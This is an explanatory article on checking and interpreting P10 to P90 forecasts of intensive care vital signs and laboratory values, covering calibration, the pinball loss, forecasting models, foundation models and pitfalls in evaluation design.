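# P10 to P90 forecasts of vital signs and laboratory values in intensive care: checking their calibration and reading them

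## What a P10 to P90 forecast claims

A P10 to P90 forecast is a range for one future measurement, such as a patient's blood pressure two hours from now. The measurement should fall at or below the lower end, P10, 10% of the time and at or below the upper end, P90, 90% of the time. It should therefore land between the two 80% of the time, so statisticians call the range an 80% prediction interval. Most forecasts of this kind also give a P50, the value that the measurement is equally likely to fall above or below.

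In intensive care, models produce these ranges for vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation) and for laboratory values such as creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Many other models predict events such as death, bleeding or kidney failure. Hinrichs, Roeschl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Short-term vital parameter forecasting in the intensive care unit* that a limited set of event models may miss some threats to a patient's recovery while giving staff more numbers to evaluate. They consider forecasting the vital signs themselves a more general approach.

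### The measurements and where they come from

Bedside monitors in intensive care measure vital signs continuously, but hospital systems save a value every few minutes, or nurses chart one about every hour. Laboratory values need a blood sample, so they are typically hours apart. Researchers rarely have live access to either kind of data, and they often use the same four public databases.

- MIMIC-III comes from a single Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 38,597 adult patients from 2001 to 2012, with vital signs that nurses verified roughly hourly and an average of 380 laboratory results per admission.
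- MIMIC-IV continues the series at the same hospital. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe 73,181 intensive care stays from 2008 to 2019. The current release runs to 2022, according to its distributor PhysioNet, and holds 94,458 stays by the count in *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying the data in plain language.
- eICU is the multi-hospital one: Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, report 200,859 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.
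- VitalDB covers surgery, not intensive care. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *VitalDB, a high-fidelity multi-parameter vital signs database in surgical patients*, recorded 6,388 operations in Seoul, with numeric values every 1 to 7 seconds.

A forecast predicts values as the database records them. The monitors behind eICU took a reading each minute, but the database stores only the median of every five minutes, so a drop in pressure that lasted ninety seconds can be missing from it. No human checked the stored values. Only 23% of eICU stays have continuous mean pressure readings from a catheter in an artery, so a model that forecasts this pressure was trained on patients whom staff chose to monitor that closely.

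### One forecast, three claims

Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimeters of mercury (mmHg). Clinicians commonly treat values below 65 mmHg as low. For example, at noon a model might use a patient's record so far to forecast MAP at 2 pm, with P10 = 62, P50 = 71 and P90 = 82 mmHg. Noon is the forecast origin, and two hours is the horizon.

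Each number is a quantile. Let Y be the MAP at 2 pm, and let F(y) be the probability that Y is y or lower, given the data available to the model at noon. The quantile at level τ is the value q for which F(q) = τ. The forecast is therefore that F(62) = 0.10, F(71) = 0.50 and F(82) = 0.90. Models usually learn to produce such numbers by minimizing the pinball loss, an error measure that penalizes forecasts above and below the outcome at different rates.

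In plain terms, the forecast makes these claims:

- There is one chance in ten that MAP will be 62 or lower.
- There is one chance in ten that it will be above 82.
- There are four chances in five that it will lie in between.

The range need not be symmetric. Here it extends 9 mmHg below the median and 11 above, which is possible because the model can estimate each quantile separately. The three numbers don't show how far the pressure might fall below P10 or rise above P90. For example, the 10% chance of a reading below P10 includes both a MAP of 60 and a MAP of 40. The forecast is also for a single reading at 2 pm, not the lowest pressure between noon and 2 pm.

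A single outcome cannot refute such a claim. If MAP is 58, it falls in a range to which the forecast gave a 10% chance. A test needs many forecasts, each with its own three numbers. Out of 1,000 readings, about 100 should fall at or below their own P10, about 100 above their own P90, and about 800 in between. The interval from P10 to P90 has a nominal coverage of 80%, and its empirical coverage is the share of readings that fall within it. For a single quantile, the equivalent of empirical coverage is the hit rate, the share of readings at or below it.

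A forecasting method is calibrated if events to which it assigns probability p occur with relative frequency p (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). This definition applies to P10 and P90 separately. If 2% of readings fall at or below P10 and 18% fall above P90, the interval still covers 80% of readings, but both ends are miscalibrated.

### Three ranges it resembles

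A P10 to P90 forecast gives a range for an individual reading, whereas a confidence interval for a mean shows how precisely an average has been estimated. The German test cohort of Hinrichs and colleagues, 2,483 patients recovering from heart or chest surgery, had a median MAP of 75 mmHg, with a quarter of readings at or below 68 and a quarter at or above 83. If MAP is roughly normally distributed and an analyst takes one reading from each patient, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would extend less than half a mmHg either way, but the middle 80% of readings would run from about 61 to about 90. Ten times as many patients would shrink the confidence interval by about two thirds without changing the spread of individual readings. The two are easy to confuse because forecasting papers often contain confidence intervals as well. Hinrichs and colleagues, for example, resampled their patients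 250 times to put 95% intervals around each model's error. Those intervals show how precisely the study measured the error and don't predict any one patient's pressure.

A laboratory reference range is the span in which most healthy people's results fall, conventionally the middle 95%. A forecast gives the range in which a particular patient's next value will probably fall, and that patient may be far from healthy. MIMIC-IV's table of laboratory results has columns for the reference limits, which an analyst could mistake for forecast limits. For example, a patient with failing kidneys might have a creatinine forecast of 2.4 to 3.1 mg/dL when the laboratory's upper limit is 1.2. A result of 2.8 would be within the forecast but badly abnormal, while a result of 1.1 would be normal but so far below the forecast that the sample might be mislabeled. For MAP, 65 serves as a similar limit. The forecast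 range of 62 to 82 extends below it, so a reading of 63 would be within the forecast without being safe.

A monitor's trend screen shows the range of a patient's past values. Suppose MAP has been between 68 and 88 since the morning. That range may be a fair guide to the next two hours if MAP fluctuated within it, but if MAP fell steadily from 88 to 68, the next readings may well be below 68. A useful forecast takes account of that fall. The past range also has no fixed probability, because it never narrows as readings accumulate and often widens, whereas P10 and P90 mean the same thing after one hour of data as after fifty.

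### Why calibration is not enough

If every patient in the German cohort got the same forecast at every moment, with a P10 of 61 and a P90 of 90, the forecast would pass a calibration test. Under the same rough assumption about the shape of the distribution, about 10% of all readings would fall at or below 61 and about 10% above 90. But a nurse could do nothing with the forecast, because a patient whose pressure is collapsing would get the same range as one who has been steady at 80 all day. The same forecast would even come close to passing in other hospitals, since the middle half of MAP readings in the American cohort that Hinrichs and colleagues used ran from 69 to 82.

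Meteorologists are familiar with this forecaster, who predicts tomorrow's weather from the long-run climate alone. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated one in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. At each step, the simulation draws a number μ, representing everything anyone could know about the current state, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues that second distribution as the forecast. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the distribution of the pooled outcomes.

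Over 10,000 repetitions, the standard calibration check could not distinguish the ideal forecaster from the climatological one. The check takes the probability that the forecaster had assigned to values at or below each outcome and tests whether these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they were for both forecasters. But the climatological forecaster's 80% interval is 3.62 units wide, 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's 2.56. It also covers 80% of outcomes only on average, with 93% coverage when μ is 0 and 62% when μ is 1.5 or −1.5. On a ward, the coverage of such a forecast would be worst for the patients who are furthest from typical.

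Even a forecaster whose intervals have a reasonable width can pass this check while every forecast is wrong. Gneiting and colleagues included one in their simulation, taken from a 2001 paper by Hamill. Each of its forecasts has one of three errors, chosen at random: it is half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or centered correctly but 30% too spread out. The share of outcomes at or below its P10 is 22% in the first case, 4% in the second and 5% in the third, which averages almost exactly 10%. A MAP model that ran high for some patients and low for others could look calibrated for the same reason.

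The climatological forecast lacks sharpness, a measure of how narrow the intervals are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so unlike calibration, it can be computed before any outcomes are known. The range of 62 to 82 is 20 mmHg wide, against 29 for the climatological range. The narrower range is an improvement only if it is still calibrated, because a model that forecast 70 to 72 for every patient would be sharper than either and nearly always wrong. Gneiting and colleagues therefore set the aim as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the narrowest intervals among calibrated forecasts.

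They conjectured that pursuing this rule is equivalent to pursuing the ideal forecast, and deliberately stated the conjecture loosely. A weaker version holds that any sufficiently calibrated forecaster must be at least as spread out as the ideal one, but they noted that passing the ordinary check alone does not guarantee even this. The rule is therefore a sound way to choose between models, but a narrow interval with the right overall coverage does not prove that a model is good. Hamill's forecaster is the reason to also check whether the coverage holds for particular kinds of patients and moments.

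### How common such ranges are

Most published forecasts of vital signs come without a range. Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* that almost all studies report only point errors, which average how far a single predicted number was from the truth. The usual measures are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error, which weights large misses more heavily. The paper gives no count, but the benchmark by Hinrichs and colleagues is one example. It compared nine forecasting methods on six vital signs, every five minutes, for horizons from 5 to 120 minutes, and scored all of them by point error.

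A point error is one figure for a whole test set, so it cannot distinguish between patients. Two patients may both have a predicted MAP of 71, with plausible values from 68 to 74 for one and from 55 to 88 for the other. A clinician might leave the first alone and stay near the second. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that, without a calibrated interval, nobody can tell whether a forecast episode of high blood pressure is a confident warning or noise in the model.

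Wang and colleagues name two exceptions in intensive care, by Phetrittikun and colleagues in 2021 and by He and Chiang in 2025. Both trained a neural network, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, to output quantiles directly. Wang and colleagues object that this method does not formally guarantee coverage and tends to do poorly on patients unlike those in the training data. Their own intervals are meant to cover 95% of values instead of 80% and extend equally far above and below the predicted value, so their widths are not directly comparable with those of a P10 to P90 range. In *OmniTFT*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) produced P10, P50 and P90 for vital signs two hours ahead and laboratory values 24 hours ahead. They caution that the bands are not uniformly calibrated across measurements and hospitals.

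## How models learn to produce quantiles

Training data record outcomes without their quantiles. For example, a patient's record may show that MAP was 71 at 2 pm, but not that it had a 10% chance of being 62 or lower. A model can still learn quantiles from such records if its training penalizes overestimates and underestimates in the right proportions, as the pinball loss does.

### The pinball loss

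Let y be the outcome, f the forecast and q the level of the quantile, such as 0.1 for P10 (τ in the definition above). The pinball loss is:

- q(y − f) when y is at or above f
- (1 − q)(f − y) when y is below f

Suppose a model forecasts a P90 of 78 mmHg. If MAP turns out to be 88, the forecast was 10 too low, and the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If MAP turns out to be 68, the forecast was 10 too high, and the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. At q = 0.9, the loss for an underprediction is therefore nine times the loss for an equal overprediction, so training pushes the forecast up until few outcomes exceed it. At q = 0.1, the ratio reverses. At q = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

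The expected loss is smallest at the quantile itself. To see why, raise the forecast by a small amount d. The loss falls by qd if the outcome lies above the forecast, which has probability 1 − F(f). It rises by (1 − q)d if the outcome lies below, which has probability F(f). The expected change is

(1 − q)F(f)d − q(1 − F(f))d = (F(f) − q)d.

Raising the forecast f reduces the expected loss while F(f) is less than q and increases it once F(f) exceeds q. The expected loss is therefore lowest where F(f) = q, which is the definition of the quantile. This argument doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution, so it also holds for skewed measurements such as creatinine.

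Suppose that five patients with similar records had MAPs of 60, 66, 71, 75 and 88 two hours later, and that a model must give all five the same forecast. The average pinball loss for five candidate forecasts is:

| Forecast (mmHg) | Loss at q = 0.1 | Loss at q = 0.5 | Loss at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | **1.2** | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| 66 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 71 | 3.3 | **3.7** | 4.1 |
| 75 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
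| 88 | 14.4 | 8.0 | **1.6** |

The forecast of 66 at q = 0.1 is 6 too high for one patient, which adds 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to the loss, and too low for three others by 5, 9 and 22, which adds 0.1 × 36 = 3.6. The total loss is 9.0, or 1.8 per patient across the five patients. Lowering the forecast to 60 reduces the loss to 1.2 per patient, but lowering it further to 55 raises it to 1.7.

With five patients, the best P10 is the lowest outcome and the best P90 is the highest, so one unusual patient could move either by many mmHg. Estimating outer quantiles takes far more data than estimating a median.

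A forecasting model gives different forecasts for different patients. Training adjusts its parameters to minimize the average loss over thousands of windows, each containing a stretch of a patient's history and the values that followed. If the model is flexible enough and there is enough data, the loss is lowest when the model gives the right quantile for each kind of history. The P10 to P90 range can then be wider for unstable patients, even if the data don't label them as unstable.

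### Networks with one output per quantile

The Temporal Fusion Transformer is the usual choice in intensive care, although its developers tested it on other data. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) describes a network designed to combine past measurements, fixed facts such as age, and anything known in advance, such as the time of day. The network first weights these inputs by relevance. A recurrent layer, which processes the series step by step, then picks up short-term patterns, and an attention layer, which relates each time step to earlier ones, picks up longer-term patterns. A separate linear formula for each quantile converts the result into P10, P50 and P90 at every horizon.

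Training minimizes the sum of the pinball losses over all three quantiles and all horizons. On electricity, traffic, retail and stock-market data, the network's pinball loss was on average 7% lower than the next best model's for P50 and 9% lower for P90. These figures measure accuracy but not how often the ranges contained the outcome.

Phetrittikun and colleagues applied the network to intensive care in 2021. *TFT-multi* (He and Chiang, 2024) extended it to forecast MAP, pulse, oxygen saturation, respiratory rate and temperature together. The study used data from 9,638 patients in MIMIC-IV, four-fifths of them for training. The model forecast the next 6.25 hours from 18.75 hours of history in 15-minute steps.

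On the test patients, the new model's P50 for MAP was off by 7.4 mmHg on average, compared with 11.9 mmHg for a Temporal Fusion Transformer trained on MAP alone. On 35,286 patients from another medical center, the errors were 6.2 and 10.1 mmHg. A vector autoregression, which predicts each vital sign as a weighted sum of recent values, came close to the new model at that center, with an error of 6.5 mmHg, but failed completely on the MIMIC-IV patients.

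He and Chiang also computed the loss only where a real measurement existed. They had filled gaps in the record by repeating the last measurement, a common step in preparing such data. A model trained to predict these repeated values would learn that vital signs hardly change, and its P10 and P90 would end up too close together.

For each patient, they calculated the share of true values between P10 and P90, then plotted the distribution of these shares. They did not report the overall share, and they ranked their model first because it "correctly bounds the most number of points". A wider range never scores worse by that standard, but an 80% interval that contains 95% of values is miscalibrated, just as one that contains 65% is.

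### Boosted trees and predicted distributions

Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To forecast P10, each tree splits the training cases into groups, for example by current MAP and drug dose, and moves each group's forecast toward the 10% quantile of its remaining errors. Analysts usually train a separate set of trees for each quantile. Trees don't process a series of measurements directly, so analysts first summarize it in features such as the last value, the recent slope and the hours since the last blood sample. This suits laboratory values, which arrive at irregular times.

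Another approach is to predict a whole distribution and calculate the quantiles from it. DeepAR, one of the networks that Lim and colleagues used for comparison, outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. If these are 71 and 8 mmHg, P10 is 71 − 1.28 × 8 = 61 mmHg and P90 is 81 mmHg. Any other quantile can be calculated from the same two numbers, and a lower quantile is never above a higher one.

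A model that assumes a shape for the distribution may assume the wrong one. Oxygen saturation cannot exceed 100%, but a normal distribution with a mean of 97 and a standard deviation of 3 has a P90 of 100.8. Lim and colleagues found that models that predict quantiles directly did better where a normal distribution fitted poorly, as with their traffic data, in which over 90% of values lay in the lowest tenth of the scale. A model can also avoid assuming a shape by dividing the scale into bins and predicting a probability for each. Chronos, a pretrained model from Amazon, originally worked this way. Its successor, Chronos-Bolt, predicts quantiles directly, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025).

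### Pretrained models without intensive care training

Time-series foundation models such as Chronos are networks trained on a large collection of unrelated series so that they can forecast new ones. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) defines zero-shot forecasting as forecasting with all parameters frozen and only the recent history of the series as input. Many such models output quantiles. *CITRAS-FM* (2026), for example, describes one that gives nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, at each time step. A hospital could therefore get a P10 to P90 range without training anything, but the model would have learned how wide to make that range from series that may behave quite differently from blood pressure.

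Gu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Vital Sign Forecasting in Healthcare?*, tested four of these models: TimesFM, Chronos, Moirai and Lag-Llama. None had been trained on vital signs. The test data came from 6,199 eICU patients and 1,089 MIMIC-III patients, with a value every five minutes. Each model received six hours of one vital sign and forecast the next three hours. For comparison, the researchers trained six conventional models on the same databases, keeping each patient's data in either the training or the test set.

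On eICU, the lowest zero-shot error for heart rate was 4.81 beats per minute, compared with 4.46 for the best conventional model. For systolic pressure, the peak pressure in each heartbeat, the errors were 11.1 and 10.0 mmHg. Across the five vital signs, the lowest zero-shot error was 7% to 12% higher than that of the best conventional model. Fine-tuning, or further training on the intensive care data, reduced the gap to 1% to 3%.

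Pretrained models have since improved. Xu and colleagues included frozen versions of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3.0 in a 2026 comparison on MIMIC-IV. The models' MAP errors were 5.6 and 5.3 mmHg, compared with 9.5 for a standard Temporal Fusion Transformer trained on intensive care data and 5.1 for the team's own OmniTFT. Both pretrained models beat OmniTFT on temperature, but their heart rate errors were more than twice its 4.1 beats per minute.

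A group at University Hospital Essen in Germany found a similar shift. *Evaluating Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting in Clinical Settings* (Pucher, Dada and colleagues, 2025) compared three frozen models with task-specific ones on three clinical problems. The task-specific models were more accurate in most cases, but the frozen models were competitive on data from outside the hospital.

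*Can one model fit all?* (Pucher, Dada and colleagues, 2026), the group's larger study, covered six problems, including vital signs, laboratory values and hospital capacity, with data from Essen, two nearby regional hospitals and MIMIC-IV. Zero-shot models often performed almost as well as optimized task-specific ones. With fine-tuning, Chronos was among the best models 19 times and TimesFM 18 times, compared with 21 times for ensembles that software assembled automatically from several model types. The pretrained models also transferred better between hospitals.

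Neither set of results shows whether the ranges are calibrated. Gu and colleagues listed two of their four models, Chronos and Lag-Llama, as probabilistic but did not measure coverage. They scored point errors and how well the forecasts detected abnormal values and changes in an early warning score. The abstract of the 2026 Essen study reports model rankings and the predictive value of forecasts converted to yes-or-no answers, but not coverage.

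A model pretrained on medical data doesn't necessarily produce quantiles. In *MIRA*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 454 billion medical data points. They reported lower average errors than other pretrained models, but they define the model's forecast as a single value for each future time.

Results from other kinds of data suggest that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 were often the most accurate, but their intervals became too narrow at long horizons. Chronos-2 had competitive accuracy and well-calibrated intervals. A hospital would need to check whether these results hold for its own patients.

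### Crossed quantiles

A model can estimate a P10 above its P50, although the true P10 can never be above the true P50. This error, called quantile crossing, can occur in the Temporal Fusion Transformer because each quantile has its own output formula and training does not force the three to stay in order. A MAP forecast with P10 = 70 and P50 = 68 is contradictory because it gives a 10% chance of 70 or lower but a 50% chance of 68 or lower. Crossing is most likely where the quantiles are close together or where the model had few similar cases to learn from.

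The simplest fix is to sort the three numbers. Sorting never increases the pinball loss summed over the quantiles. The loss for each quantile is q(y − f) plus the amount, if any, by which f exceeds y. Reordering the forecasts doesn't change the total of the second part, and the total of the first part is smallest when larger forecasts are paired with larger values of q. In the example, swapping 70 and 68 reduces the total loss by (0.5 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.8, whatever MAP turns out to be.

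A designer can also prevent crossing by having the network output P10 and two positive gaps, so that P50 is P10 plus the first gap and P90 is P50 plus the second. Neither this method nor sorting calibrates the range. Sorting can also hide crossings that would warn of a problem, so an evaluator should first count the crossings in the raw output.

### Overfitting

A large enough network can memorize its training cases. If MAP was 71 in one training window, the loss for that window is zero when P10, P50 and P90 are all 71. Overfitting therefore tends to make the ranges too narrow, so more than 20% of new patients' values fall outside them. This problem can't be detected from the training loss, which keeps falling.

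Intensive care datasets also contain fewer independent examples than their size suggests. Gu and colleagues cut their recordings into nine-hour windows that started two hours apart, so neighboring windows shared seven hours of data. Their 95,420 eICU windows came from 6,199 patients, or about 15 per patient. A model that has learned patterns specific to one patient may do well on that patient's other windows but poorly on patients it hasn't seen.

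To limit overfitting, Xu and colleagues, like He and Chiang, switched off a random 30% of connections at each training step (dropout) and stopped training once improvement stalled (early stopping). Early stopping doesn't protect each quantile equally. If outcomes are normally distributed and the forecasts are correct, P50 accounts for 53% of the combined pinball loss and P10 and P90 for about 23% each. The combined loss may therefore keep improving because the P50 forecasts are getting better, even while the P10 and P90 forecasts are getting worse.

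### Forecasts fed back as inputs

Some models forecast only a short way ahead. To reach a longer horizon, the software adds the forecast to the patient's history as if it were a measurement and runs the model again. If it adds only the P50, each new forecast leaves out the uncertainty in the earlier ones.

Suppose MAP changes every half hour by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, independently of earlier changes. After four steps, or two hours, the standard deviation is 4 × √4 = 8 mmHg, and the correct 80% range extends 10.3 mmHg either side of the median. A model that is perfectly calibrated half an hour ahead, but takes its previous P50 as input in place of a real reading, gives a range of 5.1 mmHg either side at every step. At two hours, that range covers only 48% of outcomes.

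One remedy is to draw a random value from the predicted distribution at each step instead of using the median, repeat the run several hundred times, and take the quantiles of the simulated paths. Direct models such as the Temporal Fusion Transformer avoid the problem by learning separate quantiles for each horizon. TiRex, a pretrained model, treats the future as a stretch of missing values to fill in. According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), this prevents errors from building up.

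Whether a forecast needs feedback can depend on how often values are recorded. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, Chronos-Bolt predicts 64 steps at once. That covers more than five hours if there is a value every five minutes, so a two-hour forecast needs no feedback, but only just over an hour if there is a value every minute, so the same forecast would need it. Feedback would produce over-confidence that grows with the horizon. TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 show this pattern, though other features of those models could also explain it.

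The gain in accuracy from feedback can be small. *DRIFT* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combined a direct forecast with limited corrections from a step-by-step model. In 6,046 MIMIC-IV admissions, its MAP error at 8, 24 and 48 hours was on average 0.67% lower than that of a Temporal Fusion Transformer that also took treatments into account.

### Rebalanced training data

Most hours in intensive care are uneventful, so the training data may contain few sudden changes. Developers can compensate by sampling unstable periods more often. Xu and colleagues labeled a window volatile if the difference between the highest and lowest values in its forecast period exceeded a threshold, and drew about half of their training windows from this group. They kept the natural mix for testing. Without rebalancing, the MAP error was 6.9 mmHg instead of 5.1.

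Rebalancing the training data changes how often each outcome occurs in it, and so changes the quantiles a model learns. Suppose that, among patients whose records look alike at noon, MAP at 2 pm is 65 or lower in 40% of volatile futures and 2% of stable ones. If 10% of futures are volatile, the overall share is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%, so the true P10 is above 65. If rebalancing makes half of the training futures volatile, the overall share becomes 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%, and the model learns a P10 below 65.

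The error can be large. The percentages above follow if stable futures are normally distributed with a mean of 75.3 mmHg and a standard deviation of 5, and volatile ones with a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 12. The correct P10 to P90 range for the natural mix is then 67 to 82, but a model trained on the rebalanced mix learns 58 to 82. On real patients, only 2% of readings would fall at or below this P10, and the 80% interval would cover 89% of readings. Its lower end would also be well below 65, which would make the risk of low pressure look larger than it is.

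The distortion depends on how well the record at the forecast origin predicts whether the next two hours will be volatile. If it predicted this with certainty, the model could learn separate quantiles for each case, and the mix would not matter. But a label based on future values can't be known for certain in advance. Choosing windows by something already in the record, such as whether the patient is receiving a drug to raise blood pressure, is safer because it doesn't change the range of outcomes for any given record.

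The calculation describes a risk to test for in any model with rebalanced training. It doesn't show that a particular model's ranges are too wide, since other effects, such as overfitting, can make them narrower. The test is to compare hit rates with their labels on windows in their natural proportions. A developer can also correct the mix during training by giving each volatile window a weight of 0.2 in the loss and each stable one a weight of 1.8. This restores the natural proportions of 10% and 90% while keeping many different volatile cases in the training data.

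## Setting up the test: which patients, moments and measurements count

Coverage is the share of measurements that fall within the P10 to P90 range, and evaluators have a lot of freedom in choosing which measurements to include. Two teams could test the same model on the same hospital's records and report coverage of 70% and 95% without either making an arithmetic mistake. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know which patients the team held back for testing, when the forecasts started, which values counted as outcomes and how the team averaged the results.

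### Splitting by patient, period and hospital

All of a patient's data, including any later stays, should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, what the model has learned about individual patients will improve its test results, even though nearly every patient will be new to it in use.

This rule is easy to break by accident. In *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine*, Pasma, Wesselink and colleagues (2020) trained algorithms to recognize faulty blood pressure readings and randomly assigned each one-minute reading to training or testing. The inputs for each reading included the five readings before it and the five after, so nearly every test reading had also served as an input during training.

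Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using only one stay per patient. Zhao's VitalDB study, *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), assigned patients to groups by a calculation on their ID numbers, which kept each patient's operations in the same group. Preprocessing can also leak information, so Liu and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, used only training patients to calculate scaling factors and the medians that fill gaps in the record.

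Splitting the data by patient still tests the model under the conditions it was trained on. Testing on a later period shows whether the ranges stay calibrated when staff, equipment and treatment change. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, trained on the earlier 75% of cases from a children's intensive care unit and tested on the later 25%, with no patient in both sets. This is harder with the public databases, because eICU spans just two years and MIMIC-IV shifts its dates to protect privacy, giving only an approximate three-year period for each patient. Xu and colleagues instead tested on earlier data, using an older subset of MIMIC-III that excludes anyone who also appears in MIMIC-IV.

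Testing at other hospitals is a separate check. Xu and colleagues ran a model trained in Boston on eICU patients without changing it. Liu and colleagues trained a new model on eICU, and every hospital in their test set had also contributed training patients. They acknowledge that their results therefore don't show how the model would perform at a hospital outside the training data.

Recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's quantiles, must use data separate from the test data. If a developer shifts P10 until exactly 10% of test readings fall at or below it, the hit rate will be perfect even if the model is bad. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes recalibration fitted on validation data and gives the coverage of its 80% intervals before and after.

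Ideally, the recalibration patients are also different from those used to decide when to stop training. A model tends to do slightly better on patients used to develop it, so ranges adjusted to its errors on them may be too narrow for new patients. A full split therefore has four groups: training, model selection, recalibration and testing. Evaluators can also guard against adjustments made after seeing the test results by recording digital fingerprints of the data, models and analysis scripts before making test predictions, as Zhao did, so that any later change would show.

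### Choosing the moments

The simplest design places forecast origins at regular intervals, such as every hour of every stay. Another option is to choose them around events, for example some shortly before an episode of low pressure and others when pressure was clearly normal. Zhao notes that selecting cases around pressure thresholds can make forecasting look easier than it would on a consecutive series of moments. This selection leaves out many ambiguous moments, and clinicians at the bedside don't know in advance which kind of moment they are facing.

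Exclusion rules also affect which patients a result describes. Liu and colleagues left out 14,246 of 54,551 otherwise eligible stays because the patient had received a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, in the first six hours. Their results therefore don't describe patients who arrived in shock. Xu and colleagues dropped windows that were missing more than 30% of the past values of the measurement being forecast, so their sample favors closely monitored patients.

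Long horizons exclude patients too. In the test set of Liu and colleagues, 6,046 stays were long enough for an 8-hour forecast but only 3,535 for a 48-hour one. If coverage is lower at 48 hours, the cause could be the forecasts or the change in patients. Comparing the two horizons only on stays long enough for both rules out the change in patients.

### Scoring only real measurements

Carrying the last measurement forward to fill gaps in a record, as He and Chiang did, is reasonable for a model's inputs. When Digitale and colleagues deleted values from a complete dataset and compared several ways of restoring them, this method had the lowest error. But a carried-forward value was not measured at that time, so counting it as an outcome can make a poor forecast look excellent.

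Suppose that five patients have creatinine tests at 6 am each day and that a model gives each of them one range for all of the next 24 hours:

| Patient | Today's result (mg/dL) | P10 to P90 | Tomorrow's result | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.9 | No |
| C | 2.8 | 2.5 to 3.1 | 2.6 | Yes |
| D | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| E | 3.5 | 3.1 to 3.8 | 2.9 | No |

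The ranges contain three of the five new results, so coverage is 60%. In an hourly record with values carried forward, each patient also has 23 copies of today's result before tomorrow's arrives. All 115 copies fall within the ranges, because the model placed the ranges around today's results. Counting the copies raises coverage to 118 out of 120, or 98%. B and E, the two patients whose kidney function changed, contribute 46 hits and both misses.

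Real datasets contain about this many copied values. In the test stays of Liu and colleagues, staff measured creatinine in 7.1% of hours, and 83.4% of the hourly values were carried forward. The rest were filled in with the median of the training patients because no earlier result existed. For lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, half of all hourly values were the training median.

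At 24 hours, Liu and colleagues' model had an average squared error of 0.59 on all values and 1.04 on measured values only, across 27 variables scaled to be comparable. Part of the gap may reflect a different mix of variables, since most of the measured values are vital signs. The error for MAP, which staff recorded in 86% of hours, barely changed, from 9.89 to 9.93 mmHg.

The distortion is worst at short horizons. The median age of a carried creatinine value in this dataset was seven hours, so the "outcome" two hours after the forecast origin is usually a value that was already in the model's input. At 24 hours, it is more often a new result assigned to the wrong time.

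Evaluators should record which values were actually measured and score only those, as Xu and colleagues did. This excludes values that were carried forward or interpolated. *Leveraging High-Frequency Postoperative ICU Arterial Blood Pressure Data from Electronic Health Records* notes that both methods smooth out fluctuations in blood pressure, which a forecast range is supposed to anticipate.

Averaging readings within a time step also removes fluctuations. Liu and colleagues averaged all values within an hour, while Xu and colleagues took the median of each ten minutes. Suppose a model's errors for the hourly average of MAP have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, and single readings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. If both are normally distributed and independent, a range that covers 80% of hourly averages covers only 72% of single readings. A nurse who compares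 the range with the number on the monitor will see misses more often than they occurred in the test.

### When clinicians decide what to measure

A test that counts only real measurements shows how the forecasts did only when somebody chose to measure. This matters less for vital signs because monitors run most of the time. Laboratory tests depend much more on a clinician's decision, and clinicians tend to order them when they are worried.

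Allyn, Devineau and colleagues (2022), in *A descriptive study of routine laboratory testing in intensive care unit*, examined 138,734 eICU stays. The median time between blood chemistry tests was 10 hours, with a quarter of the gaps at 5 hours or less and a quarter at 23 or more. After adjustment for other factors, the sickest quarter of patients on admission had 59% more chemistry tests per day than the least sick quarter. Patients with an arterial catheter had 35% more than those without, and teaching hospitals ran 20% more than other hospitals. The share of patients tested each day rose after the second day even as most results moved toward normal, so concern about a patient's condition wasn't the only reason for testing.

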